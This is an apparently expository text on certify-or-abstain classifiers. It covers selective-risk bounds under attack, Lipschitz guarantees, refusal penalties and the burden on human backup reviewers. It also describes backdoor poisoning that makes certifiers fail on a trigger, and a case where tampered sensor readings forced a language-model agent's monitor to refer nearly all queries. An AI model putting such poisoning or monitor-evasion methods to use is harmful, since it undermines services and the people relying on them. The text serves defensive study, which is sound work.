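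By the earlier guarantee, an attacker with a budget of $r$ can get a wrong answer on at most the 23.0% of images that the base classifier mislabels. With a budget of $2r$, the halfway argument covers only the 58.4% of images that are correctly labelled and certified, so the limit rises to 41.6%. The increase comes from the 18.6% of images that are correctly labelled but not certified. Beyond $2r$, the two figures give no limit.

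The 23.0% figure may overstate how often an attacker can succeed. To make the model return a wrong label, the attacker must find a point within $r$ of the clean image where the certifier passes that label for the whole surrounding ball. If the network mislabels only a thin region of inputs around the image, no such point exists. The share of images on which an attacker can succeed is therefore at least the share that get a certified wrong answer without an attack, and at most 23.0%.

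### How an attack can raise selective risk

These limits count wrong answers as a share of all inputs. A user who sees only the answers the model gives is more interested in the selective risk, which is the share of those answers that are wrong. An attacker can raise this risk without causing any new mistakes, by making the model withhold correct answers.

Take 1,000 images that match the GloRo figures, and suppose that the certifier passes 50 of the 230 wrong labels. (The 50 is invented for the example, as are the attacker's successes.)

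| Situation | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers as a share of all images | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 584 | 50 | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| The attacker suppresses 400 correct answers | 184 | 50 | 5.0% | 21.4% |
| He also gets 60 withheld wrong labels served | 184 | 110 | 11.0% | 37.4% |

The share of images with wrong answers stays well below the 23.0% limit, but the selective risk is almost five times as high as before. If the attacker could suppress every correct answer, the selective risk would be 100%. To bound the selective risk, we need to know how many correct answers the attacker can't suppress.

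### Answers that an attacker cannot suppress

A global Lipschitz bound provides this information. Suppose the clean image $x$ has the label $j$, and an attacker with budget $b$ changes it into $x'$. With $K_{ij}$ as the bound on how fast the lead over class $i$ can change,

$$f_j(x') - f_i(x') \;\ge\; f_j(x) - f_i(x) - K_{ij}\, b.$$

At radius $r$, the model answers $x'$ if class $j$ leads every rival $i$ at $x'$ by more than $K_{ij}\,r$. An attack with budget $b$ can reduce each lead by at most $K_{ij}\,b$, so the model still answers $j$ under attack if $j$ leads every rival by more than $K_{ij}(r+b)$ on the clean image. When $b = r$, any image that the certifier passes at radius $2r$ keeps its answer under attack.

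In the earlier GloRo example, the first label leads by 2 and leads can change by at most 8 per unit of distance, so the label can be certified at any radius below 0.25. If the model must certify a radius of 0.1 before answering, it is guaranteed to give the same answer after any change smaller than 0.15. If it must certify a radius of 0.2, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 0.05.

An earlier version of this condition assumed that the certifier certifies every robust input. A global bound makes this assumption unnecessary, because the same $K_{ij}$ applies at the clean and the received image. A certifier that computes a new bound for each image may get a tight bound at $x$ and a loose one at $x'$, and so abstain at $x'$ even though the base classifier is robust there. The true certified radius of a smoothed classifier also changes no faster than the input, so the condition also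 holds for randomized smoothing, except for sampling error.

The LipNeXt network trained with synthetic images has a published clean accuracy of 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and a VRA of 55.8% at 108/255. If it uses the certify-or-abstain rule at half that radius, 54/255, an attacker with a budget of 54/255 can't suppress the correct answer on those 55.8% of images and can cause a wrong answer on at most 7.3% of all images. The selective risk under such an attack is therefore at most 7.3/(7.3 + 55.8), or 11.6%.

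For the smoothed CIFAR-10 network with $\sigma = 0.5$, the same calculation gives a much weaker result. Its certified accuracy was 66% at radius 0 and 22% at radius 1.0. If the required radius and the attacker's budget are both 0.5, the selective risk could be as high as 34/(34 + 22), or 61%, ignoring sampling error. The attacker's budget here is more than twice that in the LipNeXt example.

A developer can lower the limit by requiring a radius larger than the attacker's budget. Let $A(\rho)$ be the share of clean inputs that the model labels correctly and the certifier passes at radius $\rho$, and let $W(\rho)$ be the share with a wrong label that also passes. If the model serves a wrong label at $x'$, the certified radius there is greater than $r$. The clean input then has the same wrong label with a certified radius greater than $r - b$. For any budget $b$ up to $r$, this gives

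$$\text{selective risk under attack} \;\le\; \frac{W(r-b)}{W(r-b) + A(r+b)}.$$

With no attack ($b = 0$), the limit is the ordinary selective risk. With $b = r$, the numerator is the share of images that the base classifier mislabels. For $b$ between 0 and $r$, a network with low robust inaccuracy has a lower limit than its clean accuracy alone would suggest. The drawback of a larger required radius is that fewer correct answers are safe from suppression, so $A(r+b)$ falls as well.

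### Adding a statistical bound

The guaranteed-risk bound described earlier can limit the selective risk of a certify-or-abstain model on ordinary inputs, so it would reveal a model that often gives robust but wrong answers. However, it doesn't hold under attack. In the example with 1,000 images, a correct statistical bound on the selective risk for clean images might be 11%, but the attacker could still raise the selective risk to 37.4%.

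Applying the same kind of binomial bound to $W(r-b)$ and $A(r+b)$ fixes this. A developer can estimate both from a sample of clean inputs, and the certificate covers any attack within the budget. For LipNeXt at 54/255, suppose the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are a fair sample that nobody used for tuning. Then, with 99.9% confidence overall, the base error is at most about 8.2%, and an attacker can't suppress the correct answer on at least about 54.2% of inputs. The expected selective risk under attack is therefore at most about 13%.

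The repair works only if many images pass at the larger radius $r + b$. If none do, the formula gives a limit of 100%, however large the sample. The repair still assumes that the clean inputs come from the usual distribution.

### Attacks that force abstention

An attacker may want the model to stop answering, for example to disrupt a service or to move decisions to a weaker backup. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, built attacks for this purpose by training the network so that a trigger in the image, such as a pattern of pixels, makes the certifier fail, though the label may still be correct.

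Lorenz and colleagues consider two ways of planting the backdoor. The attacker may supply the finished model, as an outside manufacturer could, or add examples to training data that the victim collects. In both cases, poisoning 1% of the data lowered the certified share by up to 95 percentage points. Ordinary test images don't contain the trigger, so measuring certified accuracy on them before deployment doesn't reveal the backdoor. The researchers also adapted existing backdoor defences to this attack, but these had little or no effect.

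These attacks don't make the certifier unsound, and they don't contradict the guarantee for LipNeXt. That guarantee comes from the finished network's weights, so it holds even if someone poisoned the training data. But it covers only small changes to the input, and a visible trigger such as a sticker is usually a much larger change.

An attacker may be able to force abstentions without access to training. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for a language-model agent that schedules machine maintenance. The monitor uses a score threshold, not a robustness certificate, to decide which cases to refer to human planners. An attacker who could alter the sensor readings made it refer 96.1% of queries in one setting and 98.8% in another. The proven limit on how often the system abstains on clean data doesn't apply under attack.

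An attack that forces a model to abstain is easier to notice than one that causes wrong answers. A single abstention is weak evidence of tampering, but if the abstention rate across a fleet of machines rises far above its usual range, the operator knows there is a problem. The cause may be an attack, a new kind of machine, or a faulty batch of sensors.

### Charging for refusals

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes the usual ways to balance errors against refusals. A developer can assign a penalty to each kind of mistake and to each refusal, fix the coverage and minimise the risk, or fix the risk and maximise the coverage. A coverage target set on clean data is a poor guide to coverage when an attacker can force abstentions. With a penalty on refusals, those forced abstentions add to the measured loss.

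How heavily a refusal should be penalised depends on the application. Laidlaw and Feizi point out that a medical model can recommend further tests, and that a car can avoid an object it doesn't recognise. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that refuses to read an altered speed-limit sign. The car may then be unable to determine how fast to drive, so a person has to step in.

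Chen and colleagues criticise earlier work for never penalising a model that refuses an altered input. On MNIST, with an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation limit of 0.4, the earlier method CCAT refused only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.50%. The standard measures didn't show that, for 99.30% of the test images, some change of at most 0.02 was enough to make CCAT refuse.

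Their remedy is a charge that depends on how far the attacker has moved the input. A wrong answer costs 1. With an attacker's budget of $b$, refusing an input at distance $d$ from the clean one costs $\ell(d)$, which never increases with distance. They use two versions:

$$\ell(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d \le \alpha_0 b, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ell(d) = \left(1 - \frac{d}{b}\right)^t.$$

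The first applies the full penalty for refusing inputs with small changes and no penalty for refusing those with larger ones. The second lowers the penalty gradually as the changes get larger. The total robust loss is the average, over all clean inputs, of the largest loss an attacker can cause by changing each input.

A theorem in the paper shows when abstaining can reduce this loss. It combines two conditions already derived, for two classes and a model that abstains within $r$ of the decision boundary. A correctly labelled clean input keeps its answer after any change of up to $a$ if it is more than $a + r$ from the boundary, and no change within the budget $b$ can produce a wrong answer if the input is more than $b - r$ away. For example, suppose the budget is 8 units and $r$ is 2. A clean input slightly more than 6 units from the boundary gets a correct answer after any change of up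 to 4 units, and either a correct answer or a refusal after larger changes within the budget. If the model could not abstain, a change of 7 units could produce a wrong answer.

This leads to a method called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), which resembles the margin rule of Laidlaw and Feizi. CPR uses a PGD attack instead of a certifier, so it provides no certificate. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues set the search radius to 0.0055 (about 1.4/255), so that the model refuses about 5% of the clean images it would label correctly. Each answer requires ten steps of PGD.

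They tested it with attacks designed for the defence. Some look for a small change that the model refuses, and others for a wrong label that also survives the PGD search. These are some of the total robust losses on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, where lower is better:

| Method | Only refusing clean images costs anything | Refusing changes of up to a tenth of the budget costs 1 | Price falls gradually ($t = 2$) |
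|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (TRADES) with a confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Learned reject class of Sheikholeslami and colleagues | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| TRADES with CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 |

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* reports that CPR had the lowest loss in every comparison except MNIST at the ordinary budget with $t = 2$, where images with small changes are easy to classify and CPR refused too many with larger ones. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, CPR's best losses were 0.78 to 0.79, compared with 0.849 for the next best method. Attackers could still harm the model's performance on most images.

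The same experiments show how often an attacker can make a model refuse when he can't make it answer wrongly. On 56.7% of all CIFAR-10 images, a CPR model built on standard adversarial training answered the clean image correctly and gave no wrong answer under any attack. But it answered correctly under every attack on at most 44.4% of images. So on at least 12% of images, the attacks forced a refusal but never a wrong answer.

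It is debatable whether refusals should be penalized less when the attacker makes larger changes. Chen and colleagues reason that a good model ought to classify slightly altered images, whereas refusing may be the best it can do with heavily altered ones. This is a fair standard for judging models, but a driver who isn't told the speed limit is no better off because the sign was heavily altered. The harm depends more on which sign the model refused to classify. Chen and colleagues leave penalties that vary with the input to future work.

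### A trade-off between performance and robustness

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that if a model's decision boundary is fixed, enlarging the region in which it abstains lowers the adversarial error but raises the nominal error. The adversarial error is the share of attacked inputs that get a wrong answer. The nominal error is the share of clean inputs that the base classifier mislabels or on which the model abstains.

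Enlarging the region where the model abstains withholds correct answers on some clean inputs as well as wrong answers on some attacked ones. Under the certify-or-abstain rule, the nominal error is 100% minus the verified robust accuracy (VRA). For LipNeXt on real data, this error rises from 18.3% at radius 36/255 to 44.2% at 108/255.

Much of this result follows from the definitions, so it is weaker than it may seem. The nominal error counts a mislabelled clean input as a failure whether or not the model withholds the label, so withholding robust but wrong answers never lowers that error. Forced abstentions don't count towards the adversarial error. The theorem also keeps the decision boundary fixed. A better network can reduce both errors, as the progress from GloRo Nets to LipNeXt shows.

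Al Makdah and colleagues also ask where the model should abstain. For inputs that are single numbers, they show that in the optimal abstention region, moving any edge outwards must reduce adversarial error by the same amount per unit of added nominal error. If one edge gave more protection for the same number of lost answers, the developer could move that edge outwards and another inwards, reducing adversarial error without losing more answers. The certify-or-abstain rule generally doesn't meet this condition because it uses the same radius everywhere. However, unlike the optimal region, it doesn't require an assumption about how attacked inputs are distributed.

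### Who handles the refused cases

When a model abstains, a person or another system has to decide. Suppose a service receives 10,000 images a day and uses LipNeXt with a required radius of 36/255. If the images resemble the CIFAR-10 test set, the model withholds its answer on at most about 1,830 of them. An attacker who alters every image with a budget of 72/255 could raise that to as many as 4,420, and one who can make larger changes might suppress all 10,000 answers. A team hired for the normal workload could face more than twice as many cases under the first attack and more than five times as many under the second.

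Lorenz and colleagues argue that a backup with limited resources must then sacrifice either integrity or availability. If reviewers rush, they make more mistakes. If they take their usual care, a queue builds up, and patients wait longer for a diagnosis or customers for a payment. None of these people chose the certified radius, and a developer who reports only the model's error rate leaves out the burden on them.

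The operator may also send refused cases to an uncertified model, as *Robust and Accurate* does. This avoids the queue, but an attacker can steer inputs to the weaker model, so the whole system's error rate may be far higher than the limit for its certified part.

For these reasons, a developer should publish several figures together for the same network, norm and test inputs. Here $r$ is the radius the model requires, and $b \le r$ is the budget of the attacker the developer assumes.

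| Figure to publish | What it tells the user |
|---|---|
| Clean error of the base classifier | The largest share of inputs on which an attacker with a budget of up to $r$ can obtain a wrong answer |
| Correct and certified at $r$ (VRA) | The share of inputs that get a correct answer without an attack |
| Wrong but certified at $r$ | The share of inputs that get a wrong answer without an attack |
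| Wrong but certified at $r - b$ | With a global Lipschitz bound, a tighter limit on wrong answers under attack |
| Correct and certified at $r + b$ | With a global Lipschitz bound, the share of correct answers that the attacker can't suppress |
| Cases per day that the backup can handle, and its error rate at that load | Whether the whole system still works when an attacker forces abstentions |

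Papers on certified training usually report the first two. Measuring the wrong but certified share takes almost no extra work, since the developer already runs the certifier on every test image and only has to count the wrong labels that pass. Measuring the backup is harder, because its error rate under a normal workload may be a poor guide to how it performs when the number of cases suddenly doubles.
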